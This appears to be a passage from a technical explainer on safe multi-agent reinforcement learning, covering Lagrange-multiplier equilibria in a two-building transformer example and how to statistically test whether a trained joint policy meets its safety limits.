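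Any pair of loads that adds up to 100 kW is an equilibrium for the two buildings, provided neither building exceeds its preferred load, because neither can draw more without overloading the transformer. Each equilibrium corresponds to a different pair of multipliers.

| Load of A, load of B (kW) | λ for A | λ for B | Reward lost by A | Reward lost by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 30 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 50 |
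| 65.2, 34.8 | 0.8 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 28.9 |
| 58, 42 | 2 | 2 | 12 | 8 |
| 50, 50 | 3.3 | 0 | 33.3 | 0 |

A shared multiplier selects the third row. *Convergence Rate of Generalized Nash Equilibrium Learning in Strongly Monotone Games* (2025) formalizes this by adding a "dual player" that sets one λ for everyone. Any equilibrium of the enlarged game is also an equilibrium of the original game. The convergence result covers linear constraints and a class of games in which this equilibrium is unique, and neural-network policies generally fall outside that class. *Chance-constrained Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games for Multi-robot Interaction under Uncertainty* (2025) also uses the same multipliers for all robots, and proves that the right direction for updating them is the constraint value at the robots' current equilibrium, much as in the standard update.

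If each building keeps its own copy of λ, the starting values can affect how much each building loses. Both copies rise and fall by the same amount in each round, so a difference between them persists unless one copy reaches zero. If B's copy starts 3 higher than A's, training ends with the result in the second row of the table, where B loses 28.9 units and A loses 1.9, and the training curves would look normal. Averaging the copies, as Amaya-Corredor and colleagues do, removes the difference. Separate multipliers make more sense when each agent has its own limit, as in *The Lagrangian Method for Solving Locally Constrained Markov Games*.

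All four rows are equilibria, so equilibrium theory doesn't determine who should bear the burden of compliance, a question Tabas and colleagues left open. The shared multiplier gives the lowest total loss here, but it might not if one building's actions also affected the other's comfort.

One can at least check whether a final joint policy is an equilibrium. *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (2025) gives a test based on each agent's penalized reward, with the other agents held fixed. If the policy meets the limit, the multipliers are zero wherever there is slack, and no agent could improve its penalized reward by more than ε, then no agent can gain more than 2ε within the limit, up to small errors that the method allows for. The 29.3% policy passes this test exactly at λ ≈ 0.41, even though training with the multiplier doesn't stay there.

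### Sharing a coin or keeping the multiplier running

The most direct remedy is to give the agents the shared coin they lack. The coordinator can do this without any communication between the agents by installing the same saved policies and the same list of random numbers in both buildings before operation begins. Each program then looks up the day's number. In the A/B game, this raises the reward from 0.086 to 0.5. The two programs must agree on the date. If one program's calendar is a day off, their choices are effectively independent, and the probability of a violation rises from 50% to 75%.

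Chen, Ma and Zhou (2022), in *Finding Correlated Equilibrium of Constrained Markov Game*, give theoretical support for the case where agents have different interests. In a correlated equilibrium, a joint policy recommends an action to each agent, possibly using shared randomness, and no agent can gain by departing from its recommendations while staying within the limits. They prove that the corresponding problem has no duality gap. They also show that considering only fixed departures, such as "always choose B when told A", is not enough, because an agent might still gain by switching half the time when switching every time would break a limit.

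Under their algorithm, the violation and what agents could still gain by deviating both shrink at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$ after $T$ rounds. The bound on the number of samples grows with the ninth power of the episode length. For 288 steps, that factor alone is about $10^{22}$, so the result shows that shared randomness works in principle, but the algorithm is not practical for the buildings.

Another remedy is to keep updating λ during operation. In *The Lagrangian Method for Solving Constrained Markov Games* (2025), the agents find an equilibrium for the current λ, follow it for a time, update λ using the violations they observed, and repeat. In the A/B game, they would alternate between "both A" and "both B". These jumps spoil a single final policy, but they produce the right long-run average here because the current λ determines which plan both agents follow. The paper proves that the long-run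 costs stay within their limits with probability one, and that the changing sequence of policies is an equilibrium.

Finding a new equilibrium for every λ would be slow. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' state augmentation avoids this for a single agent by making λ an input to the policy, so one trained policy covers a range of values. For the two buildings, the coordinator could send out one value of λ a day, which existing smart meters might be able to handle. Someone would then have to measure the transformer's load during operation.

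Finding even an approximate equilibrium is intractable in general games, and the paper doesn't establish how much computation its method needs. The experiments cover only agents with identical interests. The guarantee applies only to averages over time, so an overload may be certain on a day when λ is low. An owner who wants the risk to be at most 5% every day can't use either of these remedies.

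### Settling on a single policy

If the agents must follow one fixed joint policy, training has to stop jumping. For a single agent, adding a small reward for randomness (an entropy bonus) often helps. Suppose one controller makes both choices in the A/B game, and the bonus has a weight of 0.1. The controller then picks "both A" with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(1-\lambda)/0.1}} ,$$

which changes smoothly with λ and equals 50% at λ = 1. With the step size of 0.3 used before, λ now settles at 1, and the last policy is the fair coin itself.

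Researchers call this last-iterate convergence and have studied it for single agents. ReLOAD (Moskovitz and colleagues, 2023) anticipates the next change in the gradient. Montenegro and colleagues (2024) studied policy gradients, and *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) is the most recent work. These results don't remove the gap for independent agents. A bonus can still help them, but it has to be larger. In the A/B game, a bonus weight of 0.5 for each agent makes the 29.3% policy stable. That is large compared with a reward of 1, and in a less symmetric game it would distort the agents' choices.

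It can also help to let the penalty weight respond to the current violation as well as the accumulated one. If $v$ is the measured probability of a violation, the policies train with the weight

$$\max\{0,\ \lambda+\rho\,(v-\delta)\},$$

where ρ is a positive setting. This corresponds to a squared penalty on the excess, and the controller that Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues use has a similar structure. In the A/B game with λ at 0.41, the 29.3% policy becomes the best independent policy under this penalty once ρ exceeds about 5.7. The algorithm must keep measuring $v$ while the policies change. With a frozen weight, the agents would again go to one of the extremes. They can also still get stuck at "both A" if they start close to it.

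Limiting each policy update, as in the safe gradient flow of Mestres and colleagues, avoids the multiplier. If both agents start by choosing A 10% of the time, small exact updates would raise both probabilities together until each reaches 29.3%.

Alatur and colleagues let agents take turns instead. Starting from a safe joint policy, each agent computes its best response within the limit while the others stay fixed, which is a single-agent problem without a gap. The team adopts the change that gains the most and repeats until no agent can gain noticeably. If the agents know how the environment works, every joint policy along the way is safe, and the process provably ends near an equilibrium, though it may be a bad one. From the same 10% start in the A/B game, the first agent to move raises its probability to 44%, which uses up the allowance. The other agent then can't raise its own, and the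 reward stays at 0.044, about half of what independent agents could earn.

Chen, Huang and Zhou propose a simpler rule. If the policy violates a requirement by more than a set margin, the next update reduces that violation; otherwise, it improves the reward. In their example with two requirements, this rule came close to the best independent policy from all five starting points they tried, and the policy met both requirements after about 2,500 updates.

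They also constructed a game in which this rule fails and the multiplier method succeeds in one round. The agents must choose the same action at least 90% of the time. If one agent starts with a 70% chance of choosing action 0 and the other with a 30% chance, each shifts towards the action the other favours. They meet at 50%, where neither has a reason to change and they match only half the time. This failure requires starting probabilities that add up to exactly 100% and updates without noise, so it is unlikely in ordinary training. The multiplier method's jumps in the A/B game don't depend on such a coincidence.

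## Testing whether a trained policy is safe

Training curves can't show whether the final joint policy is safe, because they come from policies that were still changing and exploring. The final policy needs a separate test on episodes that weren't used to train or select it.

### A test procedure

The first step is to freeze the joint policy, including the networks' parameters and anything else that affects the agents' actions, such as a shared list of random numbers. If λ keeps changing in operation, its update rule has to run during the test.

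During the test, the agents should choose actions exactly as they will in operation. Many test programs replace a random policy with its most likely action, which can change the result completely. In the A/B game, agents that each choose A 29.3% of the time violate the constraint in half of all rounds. Their most likely action is B, so a test that uses only B would find no violations.

Every test episode needs its own random starting state, weather and occupants. Thirty consecutive days from one cold month are not independent episodes, because the weather and battery charge carry over from day to day. Testers also need to fix the policy before drawing the test episodes. The statistical guarantee in *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026) relies on this order, which keeps the episodes' outcomes independent.

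During each episode, record C at every step, without discounting. Four results should come out of this record:

- the mean cost of an episode
- the share of episodes with a violation
- the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes
- the return.

In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) propose a test for policies whose inner workings the buyer can't inspect. An episode fails if it exceeds the safety budget or if the agent doesn't complete its task. The test includes task completion because a policy can be safe by doing nothing useful. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes with a simulated car trained by PPO with a multiplier. The car exceeded the safety budget in 3.7% of episodes, which would have passed a 5% limit. But it failed at its task in 10.1%, and 13.7% of episodes failed in at least one of the two ways.

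### How many episodes a claim needs

If a joint policy is unsafe in a share $p$ of episodes, the probability that $N$ independent episodes are all safe is $(1-p)^N$. For $p$ = 5% and $N$ = 59, this is 4.8%. If 59 test episodes are all safe, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that the policy is unsafe in at most 5% of episodes, because a policy that is unsafe more often would have less than a 5% chance of this result. With 58 episodes, the chance could be as high as 5.1%, so 59 is the minimum.

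Testing a limit of 1% takes 299 episodes without a failure. As a rule of thumb, the number of episodes is 3 divided by the limit. If the transformer may trip on no more than one day in 7,000, the test needs about 21,000 simulated days without a trip, or more than 57 years. Only a simulator can provide that many days, so the result applies to the simulated transformer.

*ProbTest* (2025) uses this kind of calculation to look for faults in trained policies. It sets the number of runs so that a fault of a given probability should show up at least 95% of the time. In repeated trials, it found the faults at least 99% of the time.

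If some test episodes are unsafe, supporting the claim takes more episodes. The counts below are for 95% confidence. Hallee and Metzroth (2017) used the same counts in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods* to decide how many runs a nuclear safety calculation needs.

| Unsafe episodes seen | Episodes needed for "at most 5% unsafe" | Episodes needed for "at most 1% unsafe" |
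|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |
| 3 | 153 | 773 |
| 4 | 181 | 913 |

For any other result, with $k$ unsafe episodes out of $N$, the upper bound on the unsafe share is the value of $p$ that solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{N}{j}p^j(1-p)^{N-j}=0.05 .$$

Five unsafe episodes out of 100 give an upper bound of about 10% on the probability of an unsafe episode, so a designer can't claim from that result that at least 95% of episodes are safe.

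The same counts also give a bound on severity. If the designer records the largest overload of each day, then with 95% confidence, at most 5% of days will have an overload above the largest of 59 such values, or above the fourth largest of 153. The second bound is usually tighter. When Hallee and Metzroth tried both on a normal distribution, the first was 41% too high on average and the second 21%, so they recommended 153 runs.

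A short test also rejects many good policies. A policy that is unsafe on 2% of days has only a 30% chance of passing 59 episodes without a violation, but a 70% chance of passing a test of 181 episodes that allows four violations. Failing the test therefore doesn't prove that a policy breaks the limit. Lu and Yi check each candidate on fresh episodes and label it "unresolved" if it doesn't pass. Their simple formula requires about 18,400 episodes to separate a 3% risk from a 5% limit at 95% confidence, whereas the exact calculation above requires roughly 1,500.

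The designer has to fix the number of episodes and the number of violations allowed before the test starts. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, warn that a rule chosen after seeing results needs its own calibration. Suppose a designer plans 59 episodes, sees one violation, and continues to 93 because the table allows one violation in 93 episodes. A policy that is unsafe in exactly 5% of episodes then passes 7.5% of the time instead of 4.8%. Extending again to 124 episodes raises this to 9.3%. GS and colleagues suggest adding episodes as long as early results look promising, but unless the designer corrects for these extensions, the stated confidence is too high.

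A mean is harder to bound than a share of episodes, because a few very costly episodes can dominate it. For one policy, GS and colleagues measured an average cost of 29.3 over 10,000 episodes but could guarantee only that the true mean was below 44.3, because their bound allowed for costs of up to 1,000. The average return was 21.7, but they could guarantee only that the true mean was above −278, which is too low to be useful.

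The average of the worst 10% has a different problem, which is that small samples tend to understate it. The earlier policy has a cost of 0 in 90% of episodes and 100 in the rest, so the true average of its worst 10% is 100. If a test of 100 episodes includes only seven with a cost of 100, the worst ten average 70. If it includes thirteen, the worst ten still average only 100. Over many such tests, the estimate averages 88. With 1,000 episodes per test, it averages 96.

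### Choosing the best of several checkpoints

Training programs usually save checkpoints, which are copies of the policies at different stages. Designers often test several and keep the one with the best result. That result overstates how safe the checkpoint is, because the checkpoint was chosen partly for its luck in the test.

Suppose ten checkpoints are each unsafe on exactly 5% of days, and the designer runs 59 episodes with each. The chance that at least one of them completes all 59 without an unsafe one is 39%. If the designer reports only that checkpoint, readers will think the evidence is much stronger than it is.

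The simplest remedy is to choose a checkpoint on one set of episodes and test it on another. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses ten episodes to choose a checkpoint from each training run, then tests it on 1,000 more. A designer who uses a single set for both needs a stricter test. With ten candidates, the chance of wrongly passing each one must be at most 0.5%, which requires 104 episodes without a violation instead of 59. The same correction applies if the chosen checkpoint fails its new test and the designer tries the next best one.

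Results from several training runs should be kept separate because pooling them can hide an unsafe policy. If nine runs produce policies that are always safe and the tenth produces one that is unsafe in half its test episodes, 95% of all test episodes are safe, even though the tenth policy should not be deployed. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* therefore also reports the largest violation in any episode and the lowest share of safe episodes in any run.

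### What the worst 10% of episodes cost

Tetteh and Fleming ran this kind of test on five standard algorithms for training under an expected-cost limit. The tasks came from Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated benchmarks. In the three navigation tasks, a simple robot moves toward goals or buttons and incurs a cost at every step in which it touches a hazard or breaks another rule. The cost budget was 25 per episode of up to 1,000 steps. They ran each final policy for 100 episodes, with a new layout every time and no random exploration. The table shows averages over the available training runs, usually three.

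| Task | Algorithm | Return | Mean cost | Average cost of the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 7.9 | 87 | 350 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 51 | 455 |
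| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 11.1 | 86 | 246 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 5.2 | 79 | 353 |

In every row, the worst 10% of episodes cost between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. CPO on PointGoal1 is the only case where the mean cost was within the budget, so it is the only one that would have looked safe from the mean alone. The worst tenth of its episodes accounted for nearly three quarters of its total cost, and its return was little more than a tenth of that of the best algorithms. In the other eight results, even the mean cost exceeded the budget, so the study also shows that training under an expected constraint doesn't ensure that the final policy meets it.

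Tetteh and Fleming then tried four families of stricter or tail-aware constraints on PointGoal1:

- a critic that predicts whether a violation lies ahead, and tells the policy when to pursue reward and when to avoid danger
- the remaining budget as an extra input, with a penalty in place of the reward once it has run out
- a multiplier that responds to the worst recent episodes
- a critic that predicts the whole distribution of future costs.

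All of them failed. As the penalties grew stronger, the return fell toward zero, while the worst 10% of episodes still had costs above about 130. The last two families did no better on PointButton1, where the worst 10% had costs between 200 and 420. In the highest-cost navigation episodes examined, violations built up over long stretches rather than in one brief accident.

The results were much better on four locomotion tasks, in which simulated robots must run without exceeding a speed limit. Tetteh and Fleming used OQ-SAC, which penalizes the worst quarter of predicted costs, tries promising actions during training and keeps λ fixed. They called a method safe on a task only if the worst 10% of costs averaged at most 25 in every training run. OQ-SAC met this standard on three tasks and missed it on the fourth because one of five runs averaged 28.3. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, OQ-SAC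 had no violations and a return of 2,868. SAC-Lagrangian had a higher return, 3,255, but its worst 10% of costs averaged 597.

Simpler methods also worked on some tasks. On HalfCheetah and Hopper, a one-legged robot, OQ-SAC remained safe when it penalized the mean cost instead of the worst outcomes. SAC-Lagrangian became safe on HalfCheetah when its training target was 10 instead of 25, although its return was only 1,693 and the comparison used a single run. In this second comparison, no method succeeded on any of the four navigation tasks. On PointPush1, OQ-SAC's mean cost of 20 looks acceptable, but its cost in the worst 10% of outcomes was 204.

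The proposed explanation is that the worst episodes can be controlled if a policy can often produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. On HalfCheetah, all 200 episodes in one test were safe, with a median return of 2,931. On PointButton1, only 7% were safe. The explanation fits these results but partly restates them. If the worst 10% of episodes have an average cost of at most 25, then at least 90% of all episodes must have a cost of 25 or less, so any successful policy will have frequent safe episodes. A stronger explanation would predict success from features of the task, such as how often hazards lie between the robot and its goal.

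They tested one such feature by varying the number of hazards in PointGoal1. With one, four and eight hazards, the return stayed near 27 while the cost of the worst 10% of episodes rose from 41 to 82 and then 177. With sixteen, the return fell to 7 and the cost reached 397. But with two hazards, the return was zero, and the cost of the worst 10% was 116 even though 94% of episodes were within budget. Each setting had only one training run, so this odd result may be due to chance.

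The study has other limits, most of which Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge. Most results come from three training runs, and each estimate of the worst 10% comes from only ten episodes. Each locomotion task had at least one method that controlled the worst episodes, while no navigation task did, so something else about the two kinds of task could explain the difference. Each task also had only one agent. However, the costs on navigation tasks are too far above the budget for sampling error to explain.

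Controlling violations more tightly in individual episodes doesn't always reduce the return. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) compares agents with similar returns. In one comparison, an agent trained to stay within a budget of one violation per episode exceeded it in 10% of episodes, while the closest agent trained with a multiplier did so in 55%. In their worst 10% of episodes, the two agents averaged 1.14 and 3.73 violations, respectively.

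### What changes with several agents

Testing one agent at a time can miss violations that only joint behavior produces. If building A draws 58 kW while B is switched off, the transformer is well within its rating, and the same is true if B draws 42 kW while A is off. Neither test would show that together they draw 100 kW and leave the transformer no slack. The agents have to run together, on the same simulated weather and with only the information they will have in operation.

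A passing result also applies only to the team that was tested. Suppose one training run ends with loads of 58 kW for A and 42 kW for B, and another ends with 50 kW for each. Both joint policies keep to the transformer's rating, but if the owner combines A's policy from the first run with B's from the second, the transformer carries 108 kW and exceeds it. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (2026) describes how agents that rely on fixed conventions may cope well with noisy observations yet fail when their partners behave differently. The whole team therefore needs a new test after any agent's software changes.

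Another case to test is the loss of an agent, whose effect depends on what happens to the equipment it controlled. If B's program crashes and the heating switches off, the load falls, but if a thermostat takes over and draws B's preferred 50 kW, the transformer is overloaded by 8 kW. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes* (2026) simulates drones that can fail at any step. Teams trained with varying numbers of drones kept nearly the same success rate and completion time, however likely failures were in the test. Both measure task performance, so they don't show whether the remaining drones stayed within a safety limit.

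Small disturbances can also add up across agents. Suppose the load normally leaves 10 kW of slack, and a faulty sensor in either building makes that building draw 6 kW more. Testing one fault at a time finds no violation, but both together overload the transformer by 2 kW. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* found that disturbing some agents' observations can raise the team's safety cost while its reward stays high, so the reward may not reveal the problem. It also found that the joint effect can differ from the sum of the individual effects.

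Testing a policy against one kind of disturbance doesn't show that it can handle others. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports 82,620 experiments with robot hands, drones, traffic control and voltage control. Policies that coped with disturbed actions often did not cope with disturbed observations or a changed environment. Policies that coped with a small disturbance to every agent did not necessarily cope with a large disturbance to a single agent. The experiments measured reward, not safety violations, but there is no reason to expect safety to carry over more easily from one kind of disturbance to another.

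They also tested recovery by starting episodes from the state a disturbance had left behind. For the buildings, one such state is the moment after a power cut, when both have cold rooms and empty batteries and need as much power as they can get.

GS and colleagues found that the type of disturbance matters a lot even with one agent. One of their robots failed in 2.9% of episodes under normal conditions and 3.0% with noise in its actions, but in 38.9% with noise of half that relative size in its sensors. Most of these were failures to reach the goal, but the share of episodes over the safety budget also rose, from 2.1% to 11.2%.

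Each added condition is one more chance to pass by luck, so the correction for several checkpoints applies here too. A car in the same study failed in 4.6% of episodes. If it had been tested under only one condition, the upper bound on its failure rate would have been about 4.9%, and it would have met a 5% limit. Correcting for nine conditions raised the bound to 5.1%, which is over the limit.

With many agents, testing every loss or fault separately soon becomes impractical. A team of ten can lose one member in 10 ways and two members in 45. The designer can instead draw a disturbance at random for each episode. If 59 episodes pass without a violation, they support a 5% limit on the probability of a violation under that mixture of disturbances, but not under each disturbance separately. A fault that makes up 2% of the mixture could cause a violation every time it occurs and still go unnoticed.

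### A checklist for reading a safety claim

- What counts as unsafe? GS and colleagues trained one policy toward an average cost of 25 but counted an episode as unsafe only above 100. Under mild disturbances, this gave an upper bound of about 3% on failures. With the limit at 25, the bound was about 48%.
- Does the percentage refer to steps or to whole episodes, and how long is an episode? If the figure is discounted, ask for the undiscounted one.
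- How many independent episodes did the test include, and how many were unsafe? If none were, divide 3 by the number of episodes to get the approximate upper bound at 95% confidence.
- Did the designer fix the policy, the number of episodes and the pass mark before the test? If the designer chose among checkpoints, the test must use new episodes.
- How much did the worst 10% of episodes cost, and how many episodes does that average include? With ten or fewer, treat it as a rough estimate that is probably too low.
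- What return did the policy earn, compared with training without the constraint? A very low return may mean that the agents are safe only because they do little.
- Does the figure describe the policy that will go into operation, or an average over several training runs? For an average, ask for the worst run.
- Did all the agents run together, with the same software, action selection and information as in operation?
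- Which disturbances did the test include, and did it cover a replaced partner, a lost agent and several faults at once?
- Did the test use a simulator or the real equipment? If it used a simulator, ask how its loads, weather and sensor errors compare with measurements from the site.
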